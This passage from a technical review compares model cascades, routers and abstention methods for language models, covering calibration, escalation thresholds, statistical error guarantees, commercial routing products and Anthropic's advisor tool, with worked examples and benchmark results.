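The Claude and GPT cascades stayed within the target of 0.02 of the large model's agreement, and the Gemini cascade missed it by 0.007. The study concludes that the outcome depended on the quality of the confidence signal, and that the bottleneck was how well the signal separated right decisions from wrong ones. Calibration, it says, instead makes a threshold more likely to work in a new setting.

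The Gemini cascade closed 61% of the gap between its small and large models, compared with 53% for the Claude cascade, but it could not escalate enough decisions to meet the target. The small model gave most decisions a confidence of 0.99 or 1.00, and the highest threshold tested was 0.99, so none of the thresholds tested could escalate more than 13% of decisions. Escalating some of the tied decisions at random would have avoided this limit. If agreement rises linearly with the number of extra escalations, sending about a quarter of the remaining decisions to the large model would have met the target and still saved about 58% of the cost.

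GPT-5.4 nano's high escalation rate is more likely due to its weaker ranking and the larger gap between the two GPT models than to its tendency to understate its accuracy. The study links the rate to that tendency, but tuning the threshold corrects for a uniform understatement. Because Claude Haiku had both the best ranking and the best calibration, three pairs of models are too few to separate the effects of ranking and calibration.

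Here too, the decisions that were hard for the weaker model tended to be hard for the stronger one. On the 139 decisions that Claude Haiku escalated to Opus, Haiku's agreement with the experts was only 0.211. Opus raised that to 0.471, a clear improvement but far below its 0.819 over all decisions. Some of these cases were probably ambiguous. On the 213 decisions where the experts split two to one, Haiku's confidence had an AUROC of 0.620 and a calibration error of 0.209.

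The Claude cascade was also faster, with a median decision time of 2.1 seconds compared with 5.3 seconds for Opus alone, which matters when a student is waiting for the next question. The slowest 5% of the cascade's decisions took more than 8 seconds because escalation requires running both models. All the evidence comes from four mathematics problems with yes-or-no criteria, so a developer would have to retest the confidence signal for other work.

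### Comparing calibrated confidence between two models

In the grading system, only the order of the confidence values affected the choice of threshold. Calibration can change escalation decisions when a system compares one model's confidence with another's. For example, the method by Hao and colleagues groups questions by the small model's confidence and escalates the groups where the large model has the greatest advantage.

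An invented example shows why the order can change. The raw figures are the models' uncalibrated confidence, and the calibrated figures match their true accuracy.

| Group | Small model, raw | Large model, raw | Raw advantage | Small model, calibrated | Large model, calibrated | Calibrated advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

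Calibration keeps group A above group B for each model, but the stronger model's advantage, which was larger on B, becomes larger on A. A system that can escalate only one group would choose B using the raw figures and gain 15 points on it, but would choose A using the calibrated figures and gain 30.

Hao and colleagues tested the method with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters on two programming benchmarks, MMLU, GSM8K and a set of science questions. Calibrated comparison beat uncalibrated comparison on all five, whatever share of questions stayed with the small model. It also beat a router from RouteLLM, an earlier system.

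They summarised the results as the share of the gap between the two models that the cascade recovers, averaged over all cost levels. Random choice gets 0.5. With Platt scaling, the cascade got 0.70 on MMLU, 0.75 on GSM8K and 0.69 on one of the programming sets. Other calibration methods changed these values by at most 0.03. On two benchmarks, the researchers also varied the number of groups from 5 to 100, which again changed the values by at most 0.03.

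These results are good evidence that raw confidence values from different models are hard to compare, but weaker evidence that a developer needs calibration. Fitting the calibration curves requires labelled answers from both models, and a developer could use the same labels to measure each model's accuracy in every group directly. The published comparisons do not include this simpler method. Calibration also made almost no difference for a pair of image classifiers, because the small one was already well calibrated.

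In the image tests, the average share recovered was 0.80 on ordinary photographs. Severe artificial fog reduced it to 0.54, barely above random choice.

### Learning when to stop without a quality score

Every cascade so far first estimates quality and then uses the estimate to decide whether to stop or continue. In August 2026, Huang, Wang and colleagues argued in *RLCascadeRouter* that a better estimate does not always give a better decision. Suppose that continuing is worth 0.10 and stopping is worth 0. One predictor estimates these values as −0.10 and 0, and another as 0.25 and 0.15. The first has the smaller total squared error, 0.04 compared with 0.045, but it leads the system to stop when it should continue. The second overestimates both values, but the system correctly continues because the estimate for continuing is still higher.

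Their system therefore has no separate quality estimator. After each answer, a small network either stops or picks any unused model, up to three in total. It bases this choice on the question, the latest answer, the models already used and the cost so far. Reinforcement learning trains the network with a reward that combines final performance and cost, and a weight sets how much performance counts.

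The researchers tested it with 13 models on ten benchmarks. The costs are in the benchmark's own units.

| System | Average performance | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone, the best single model | 65.12% | 124.81 |
| FrugalGPT, a cascade with a learned quality score | 66.36% | 124.31 |
| Avengers-Pro, a router | 67.84% | 135.65 |
| RLCascadeRouter, performance only | 68.81% | 180.22 |
| RLCascadeRouter, a cheaper setting | 67.29% | 85.41 |

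The most accurate setting, trained with a reward that ignored cost, beat GPT-5 by 3.7 points but cost 44% more. The cheaper setting is the better argument for the method, since it beat GPT-5 by 2.2 points at 32% lower cost. The system's lead over Avengers-Pro came mainly from three benchmarks, which cover factual questions, open-ended requests and tool use.

Huang and colleagues also replaced the learned stopping decision with a quality score and a calibrated threshold, keeping the rest of the system. With the performance-only setting, this version reached 67.70% at a cost of 135.76, so learned stopping added 1.1 points for a 33% higher cost. With performance and cost weighted equally, it added 0.7 points for 2% more. At another setting, the full system reached 68.08% at a cost of 108.07, which is better and cheaper than the performance-only score-based version. But the researchers tried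 21 settings of the full system and only three of the score-based one, so the comparison is biased towards learned stopping.

The network also receives a label naming the benchmark each question comes from. A commercial system would rarely have such clean labels for its users' questions, and the gains might be smaller without them. Average performance also fell, from 59.3% to 54.0%, when the researchers replaced the three most-used models without retraining the network. After retraining it was 60.6%, so the drop was not due to weaker replacement models.

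### Using the best-of-n score as the trigger

The cascades in these four studies take only one answer from each model. None of the studies tests the complete system, in which the score of the best-of-n winner determines whether to escalate.

Other work covers parts of this approach. Balaji's system withheld an answer when the winning score fell below a threshold, and had no stronger model to call. Pishehvar and colleagues did escalate, but based on disagreement among the answers rather than a learned score. BEST-Route, a router that Ding, Mallick and colleagues published in 2025, chooses both a model and the number of answers to sample from it, but makes both choices before generating any answers.

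There is therefore very little direct evidence for the combined system. The gains from selection and escalation can't just be added, because selection changes the questions on which escalation can help. If a small model gets 60% right with one answer and 70% with the best of eight, a strong model that gets 80% right leads by 10 points instead of 20. Generating eight answers also makes the first stage more expensive. A fair test would compare the combined system with a cascade that generates a single first answer and has the same total budget.

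### Routers in commercial products

The best-known commercial router was the one OpenAI added to ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. It sent each message to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model, based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools needed, and explicit requests such as asking the model to think hard. OpenAI said it trained the router on users' manual switches between models, their preferences between responses, and measured correctness, but it included no calibration figures in the launch announcement. In December 2025 the company withdrew automatic routing for free users and made the fast model their default.

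Cloudflare's *Cut your AI spend with AI Gateway's Auto Router* (2026) announced on September 30 a router for AI Gateway, a service that passes developers' requests to models from many companies. A classifier rates the complexity of each request, and the router weighs the expected quality of the output against the price of the tokens. According to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway, Picking a Model per Request* (2026), the classifier also scores ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context. The product was in public beta in October.

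In Cloudflare's own benchmark, Auto Router's success rate was ten points below that of Claude Opus 5.5, at a third of the cost. It is hard to judge from these two figures how well it chooses models, because random routing could produce similar ones. If a cheap model cost a tenth as much as Opus and succeeded 15 points less often, sending a random 26% of requests to Opus and the rest to the cheap model would also cost a third as much as using Opus alone, with a success rate 11 points lower. The figures also don't show whether the classifier's scores match the real chance that a cheap model will fail. InfoQ adds that practitioners have questioned how reliable a judgment about stakes remains over a long session, in which an agent may reach a risky step well after the first request.

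Another vendor's test, LiteLLM's *Auto Routing Benchmark*, included the missing comparison. It compared two of LiteLLM's own routers with a control that randomly shuffled the choice of model at the same cost. One router estimated complexity with fixed rules, and the other used the meaning of the request. At savings of about 58%, the meaning-based router got 82 of 90 questions with exact answers right, and the rule-based one got 71. Only the meaning-based router did significantly better than the control. The rules' estimate of complexity was therefore a poor guide to when the cheap model would be good enough, although Cloudflare's trained classifier may well do better.

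The programming tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot can also choose a model automatically. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that Cursor charges a fixed price for this option and keeps any savings. With a fixed price, the company pays for the stronger model while the user has to deal with the errors, so the company's best threshold can be too low for the user.

### Anthropic's advisor tool

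Anthropic's version, introduced in *The advisor strategy* (April 2026), is closer to a cascade because the cheaper model starts work before the stronger one gets involved. The cheaper model, called the executor, carries out a long task such as fixing a program. When it reaches a decision it can't reasonably solve, it can consult the stronger model, called the advisor, which reads the whole conversation and returns a plan or a correction. The executor then continues. The advice is typically 400 to 700 tokens long, and the executor writes everything the user sees.

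The executor decides when to call the advisor, just as it decides when to search the web, and no separate scorer or threshold triggers the call. Anthropic's documentation, *Advisor tool*, still lists the feature as a beta, with support for models as recent as Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Escalate hard decisions with the advisor tool* labels the version for the programming tool Claude Code experimental. In Claude Code, the executor typically consults the advisor before committing to an approach, when an error keeps recurring, and before declaring a task complete.

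In Anthropic's launch tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Opus 4.6 as its advisor solved 2.7 percentage points more problems on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of software issues, than Sonnet alone, at 11.9% lower cost per task. But Sonnet alone used extended reasoning, while the run with the advisor had it turned off and added a special coding prompt, so the difference cannot be credited to the advisor alone. On BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find information on the web, Haiku 4.5 scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with an advisor. Both of those runs had reasoning turned off, so this result is better evidence of the advisor's effect.

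Neither the launch post nor the documentation gives calibration figures, such as how often the executor would have failed without help on the tasks where it called the advisor. The documentation does report that, without special instructions, executors tended to call the advisor too rarely on coding tasks. When Anthropic added a short reminder before the second step to increase these calls, Haiku 4.5's success rate rose by about 7 points, Sonnet's did not measurably change, and Opus's fell slightly.

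The timing of advisor calls mattered as well as their number. After the reminder, Sonnet called the advisor immediately in 74% of attempts and Haiku in 98%, sometimes before the executor had gathered enough information for useful advice. On tasks where the first call normally came at the seventh step or later, the early reminder coincided with a drop of 3 to 4 points. A cascade for single questions avoids this problem because the answer is complete before the system decides whether to escalate.

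Anthropic also tested a stricter instruction that requires the executor to consult before it first changes a file, however easy the change looks. A close variant raised Haiku's success rate on coding by about 7.5 points but lowered its web research score by about 4 points. A similar instruction added 7 to 10 points on tasks where Opus had been consulting too rarely, but it caused needless consultations on other tasks and left the average over mixed work roughly unchanged. One rule for consulting did not suit every kind of task, just as a single threshold did not suit both mathematics and history questions, and Anthropic recommends choosing the instruction by type of work.

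## Error guarantees, abstention and stronger checks

Few scorers are calibrated well enough for a developer to infer an error rate from the score. A developer can still limit the error rate among accepted answers by testing thresholds on labelled examples and allowing for sampling error. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) did this in *Trust or Escalate* for judges that pick the better of two answers. They counted a verdict as right if it matched the majority of human annotators, so their guarantee concerns agreement with people, and both answers could still be wrong.

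### Confidence from simulated annotators

A judge tends to assign too high a probability to its own verdict. For GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot answers, the calibration error of these probabilities was 0.217. Jung and colleagues instead show the judge a few past choices by one human annotator and ask it to predict that person's choice on the new pair. They repeat this with examples from other annotators, usually up to five, and average the probabilities. If five simulated annotators prefer answer A with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5, the verdict is A with confidence 0.7.

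This reduced GPT-4-turbo's calibration error to 0.095 and raised its AUROC from 0.642 to 0.723. Most of the improvement did not depend on real preferences. When the researchers assigned the choices in the examples at random, the calibration error was still 0.113 and the AUROC 0.705, so most of the gain probably came from averaging over varied prompts.

### Testing the threshold

Let α be the highest acceptable error rate and δ the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. For each possible threshold, the developer counts the labelled cases that the judge would accept, n, and the errors among them, w. The threshold passes if

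P(Bin(n, α) ≤ w) ≤ δ,

where Bin(n, α) is the number of errors in n verdicts that are each wrong with probability α. In other words, a judge with an error rate of α would rarely make so few errors.

The developer tests thresholds from strictest to laxest, stops at the first failure and uses the last one that passed. In this invented example, α and δ are both 0.10.

| Threshold | Accepted | Errors | Most errors allowed | Result |
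|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 1 | 1 | Pass |
| 0.90 | 100 | 4 | 5 | Pass |
| 0.85 | 200 | 17 | 14 | Fail |

The developer uses a threshold of 0.90. The threshold of 0.85 fails even though its measured error rate is only 8.5%, because a judge with a true error rate above 10% could easily get a measured rate that low by chance.

The fixed order matters because if a developer tried 100 thresholds and kept the laxest one that passed, many bad thresholds could pass by luck. With a fixed order, the guarantee can fail only if the first bad threshold in the sequence passes, which has probability at most δ.

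If the labelled and future cases are drawn independently from the same population, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the labelled set, the error rate among accepted verdicts is at most α. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) gives a weaker guarantee, which limits the error rate only on average over possible labelled sets. With an average limit of 10%, half of all labelled sets could produce thresholds with a 5% error rate and the other half thresholds with a 15% error rate.

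### Passing unsure cases to a stronger judge

Jung and colleagues apply the same test to a cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-turbo. They choose a threshold for the cheapest judge, remove the labelled cases that it accepts, and use the remaining cases to choose the next judge's threshold. They allow each of the three tests a failure chance of δ/3, so the chance that any of them fails is at most δ. The cascade's error rate is a weighted average of the three judges' rates, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. If GPT-4-turbo's confidence is also below its threshold, the system gives no verdict.

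The table shows results on ChatArena, a set of real chatbot conversations, across 1,000 random splits of the data. The target was 85% agreement with people, and δ was 0.10.

| Method | Cases decided | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 decides everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, confidence of at least 0.85 | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, threshold with measured agreement above 85% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
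| Cascade with tested thresholds | 63.2% | 91.0% |

Taking the confidence at face value almost never met the target. A threshold that just met the target on the labelled set met it on new cases about half the time. GPT-4 made 17.5% of the cascade's verdicts. The cases the system declined to judge were also harder for people, who agreed with one another 81.5% of the time on them, compared with 90.2% on the others.

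The savings depend on the target and the number of simulated annotators. With one simulated annotator and a target of 80%, the cascade decided 77.6% of cases at 21.5% of the cost of having GPT-4 judge every case once. With a target of 85%, it decided 60.9% at 65.5% of that cost. Using five simulated annotators at the 85% target raised the share decided to 63.2%, but the cost rose to 2.8 times the GPT-4 baseline.

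Web search can make a check stronger without a larger model. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) used a language model to judge whether answers to factual questions were correct. When its confidence was low, the judge searched the web and judged again, with a separate threshold for the new verdict. With an error limit of 20%, a Qwen3-8B judge could decide 7% of NQ-Open answers without this second step and 82% with it.

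Their proof covers a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the main method searches many pairs and keeps the one that accepts the most cases. They also report a stricter version that corrects for this search. In the main experiments, the average error rate over 100 splits never exceeded the limit, but this average does not show how many individual splits stayed within it.

### Reject, accept or check

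A learned score can also justify rejecting an answer without a stronger check. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) distinguish weak verification, such as a learned score, from strong verification, such as inspection by an expert. They treat strong verification as always right. Unlike a stronger answering model, a strong check only accepts or rejects the existing answer.

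They prove that, with a calibrated weak score, an optimal policy needs only two thresholds. Let a strong check cost 1, accepting a wrong answer cost a, and rejecting a right one cost b. For an answer with score s, the expected costs are

accept: a(1 − s)

reject: b × s

strong check: 1.

If a = 10 and b = 4, the system should reject answers that score below 0.25, accept those above 0.90 and run the strong check on the rest. If neither kind of mistake carries a loss greater than 2, the strong check is never better than accepting or rejecting the answer without it, whichever has the lower expected loss.

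#### Why calibration is not enough

The constant scorer in the earlier example is perfectly calibrated, because it scores every answer 0.6 and 60% of the answers are right. With the losses given above, the average loss is 4 for accepting an answer and 2.4 for rejecting it, so the system sends every answer to the strong check and the weak score doesn't reduce the number of strong checks.

Kiyani and colleagues use *sharpness* to mean how often scores are close to 0 or 1. A sharper scorer that is also perfectly calibrated gives 0.95 to 60% of the answers and 0.075 to the other 40%. The system accepts the high-scoring answers at an expected loss of 0.5 each and rejects the others at an expected loss of 0.3 each. The average loss is 0.42, and the system uses no strong checks.

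#### Thresholds that adjust during use

The online version of their method does not assume calibration. It adjusts both thresholds as results from the strong check arrive. Suppose the developer wants the system to accept at most a share α of wrong answers. Each time the strong check finds a wrong answer, the acceptance threshold τ changes as follows:

if the answer scored above τ, raise τ by η(1 − α)/q

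otherwise, lower τ by ηα/q.

Here η sets the step size and q is the probability that the system would check an answer in that score range. With α = 0.15, each increase is 0.85 units and each decrease is 0.15, so the threshold settles where about 15% of wrong answers score above it. A corresponding rule for right answers controls the rejection threshold.

The system always checks answers that score between the thresholds, so their probability of being checked, q, is 1. It also has to check a small random share of the other answers, because otherwise it could not detect that it was accepting wrong ones. Dividing each checked result by q corrects for how rarely the system checks those answers.

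This method works for any sequence of questions, even one that changes over time, but its guarantee includes a margin that shrinks slowly. With 10,000 wrong answers, a 10% chance of checking, η = 0.01 and a 10% chance of failure, the margin is about 10 percentage points, so a target of 15% guarantees only that the error rate stays below about 25%. In the experiments, the error rates settled much closer to the target.

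The limit also applies to a different quantity from the one in Trust or Escalate. If 800 of 1,000 answers are wrong and 15% of the wrong ones are accepted, users see 120 wrong answers and at most 200 right ones, so at least 37% of the accepted answers are wrong. A developer who wants to promise users that 90% of displayed answers are right needs a limit on errors among accepted answers.

Kiyani and colleagues tested the method on small Sudoku puzzles, checking each proposed digit.

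| Method | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Strong check every time | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Adaptive thresholds, 1% error targets | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Adaptive thresholds, 10% error targets | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Weak score only | 33.6% | 0 |

The method avoided almost half the strong checks and lost about one point. It saved less on the hardest MATH problems, where the weak scores were less decisive. There it solved 60% with 2 checks per problem, compared with 63.5% with 2.8.

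### Giving no answer

When no strong check is available, the system can withhold an answer, which is called abstention. Its *selective accuracy* is the accuracy of the answers it gives. A system can raise this figure by answering only the easiest questions, so it has to be read together with the share of questions answered. Many papers call that share "coverage", which is a different measure from pass@n.

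Terven and colleagues separate three steps: learning a better score, calibrating it, and setting a threshold for showing the answer. For a threshold t, a correct answer earns 1 − t points, a wrong one loses t and no answer earns 0. Showing an answer therefore gains points on average when its chance of being correct is above t. The table compares the TriviaQA results given earlier with those for the uncalibrated estimate, with points and answers averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85.

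| Score used | AUROC | Answers shown | Wrong among those shown | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own estimate, uncalibrated | 0.779 | 71.0% | 35.7% | −0.075 |
| Model's own estimate, calibrated | 0.779 | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 |
| Trained scorer, calibrated | 0.852 | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 |

Calibration turned a loss into a small gain without changing the ranking. Only the trained scorer improved the ranking. The extra labels alone did not explain its advantage, since the results barely changed when the researchers refit the model's own estimate on the scorer's 8,000 training labels.

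The researchers reused the TriviaQA calibration on NQ-Open, where about 34% of the answers that the trained scorer accepted at a threshold of 0.85 were marked wrong. A calibrated score would have kept errors below 15%. Part of the gap comes from the automatic grading, which required an exact match with a listed answer. A review of 150 responses from both datasets found 40 correct ones that the grading had marked wrong. After partial corrections, the trained scorer still averaged −0.004 points on NQ-Open, which is too close to zero to tell whether answering was worse than abstaining.

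### Abandoning an attempt midway

A system that waits for the complete answer before abstaining has already spent the compute to generate it. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, stop the model while it is still reasoning. A small network reads the model's hidden state at every token and estimates the chance that the final answer will be correct. It is trained on completed attempts, with every position in an attempt labeled 1 if the final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The model stops when the estimate falls below r, the value of using a fallback such as a person or a stronger model.

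With exact probabilities, they prove that this rule is at least as good as never stopping. It can still stop too early. Suppose the chance of success is 40%, the fallback is worth 0.5, and the next line will show whether the chance is 80% or 0%, which are equally likely. Stopping now is worth 0.5. Reading one more line and then choosing is worth ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.65, before any deduction for the extra tokens.

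On the competition problems in OlympiadBench, Phi-3-mini was right 16% of the time. When the system abandoned 90% of attempts, 64% of the remaining answers were correct, compared with 34% for the best method that decided at a fixed point. But out of 1,000 problems, the system would give only 64 correct answers instead of 160, so abandoning this many attempts is useful only if the fallback can handle many of the other 900.

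Stopping midway usually saved fewer tokens than deciding from the question alone, because the model has to write something first. It saved 63% to 86% as many tokens when abandoning 10% of attempts, and 92% to 95% as many when abandoning 90%. Calibration matters here only if the developer sets the threshold at the value of the fallback, since abandoning a fixed share of attempts depends only on how they are ranked.

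### Where the guarantees stop

An error guarantee for accepted answers as a whole can hold even when one group of those answers has a very high error rate. Suppose a shop's support system accepts 1,000 answers, with an error limit of 10%.

| Questions about | Accepted answers | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 900 | 36 | 4% |
| Warranties | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Total | 1,000 | 76 | 7.6% |

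The threshold passes the test comfortably, but two in five of the warranty answers that customers receive are wrong. With the same model and scorer, the overall error rate will exceed the limit if warranty questions later make up more than one sixth of the accepted answers, and it will reach 22% if they make up half.

If the developer tests a separate threshold for each group, with α and δ at 0.10, a group needs at least 22 accepted cases with no errors for its threshold to pass. If the developer wants the guarantee to hold for ten groups at once and divides δ equally among them, each group needs at least 44 such cases. Neither approach gives a separate guarantee for groups the developer did not test separately.

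A system can still meet its error target after some changes in its inputs. Jung and colleagues chose thresholds on answers from one set of chatbots and applied them to answers from others, and more than 90% of runs still met the target. However, the system decided fewer cases. With a target of 90% agreement, it decided 31.8% of them, compared with 48.1% in the main test in *Trust or Escalate*. Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches after three months, when more than half of the top results had changed, and the average error rates stayed within the limits. That test changed only the search results, not the questions or answers.

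Larger changes cause more failures. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested small models that choose from a list of options, for example to identify what a bank customer wants. They set thresholds using a fixed-order test like Jung and colleagues' and a 10% error limit, then applied them to nine altered settings with three training runs each. With a trained risk score, the error rate exceeded the limit in 5 of 27 tests for a 0.6-billion-parameter model and 3 of 27 for a 4-billion-parameter model. With the probability of the chosen option as the score, it exceeded the limit in 15 and 5 tests, respectively.

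The researchers' full system never exceeded a 5% error limit, but only because it answered almost nothing. On bank requests and financial news, even the smaller model's most confident 5% of decisions were wrong 30% to 60% of the time, so no threshold could have kept many answers and met the limit. When the researchers removed the correct option from the list, the full system abstained only about 40% of the time, even though every remaining choice was wrong.

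*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* bounds how much the error rate can rise when the mix of questions changes. If new kinds of question replace a fifth of the old ones, the error rate counted over all questions can rise by at most 20 percentage points, for example from 10% to 30%. This bound is too loose to reassure most users, and applying it requires knowing how much the questions have changed. Random strong checks during use, as in Kiyani and colleagues' method, can detect a rise in errors without that knowledge. But the method's thresholds depend only on the weak score and control errors averaged over all questions, so the warranty customers would need their own checks and thresholds.
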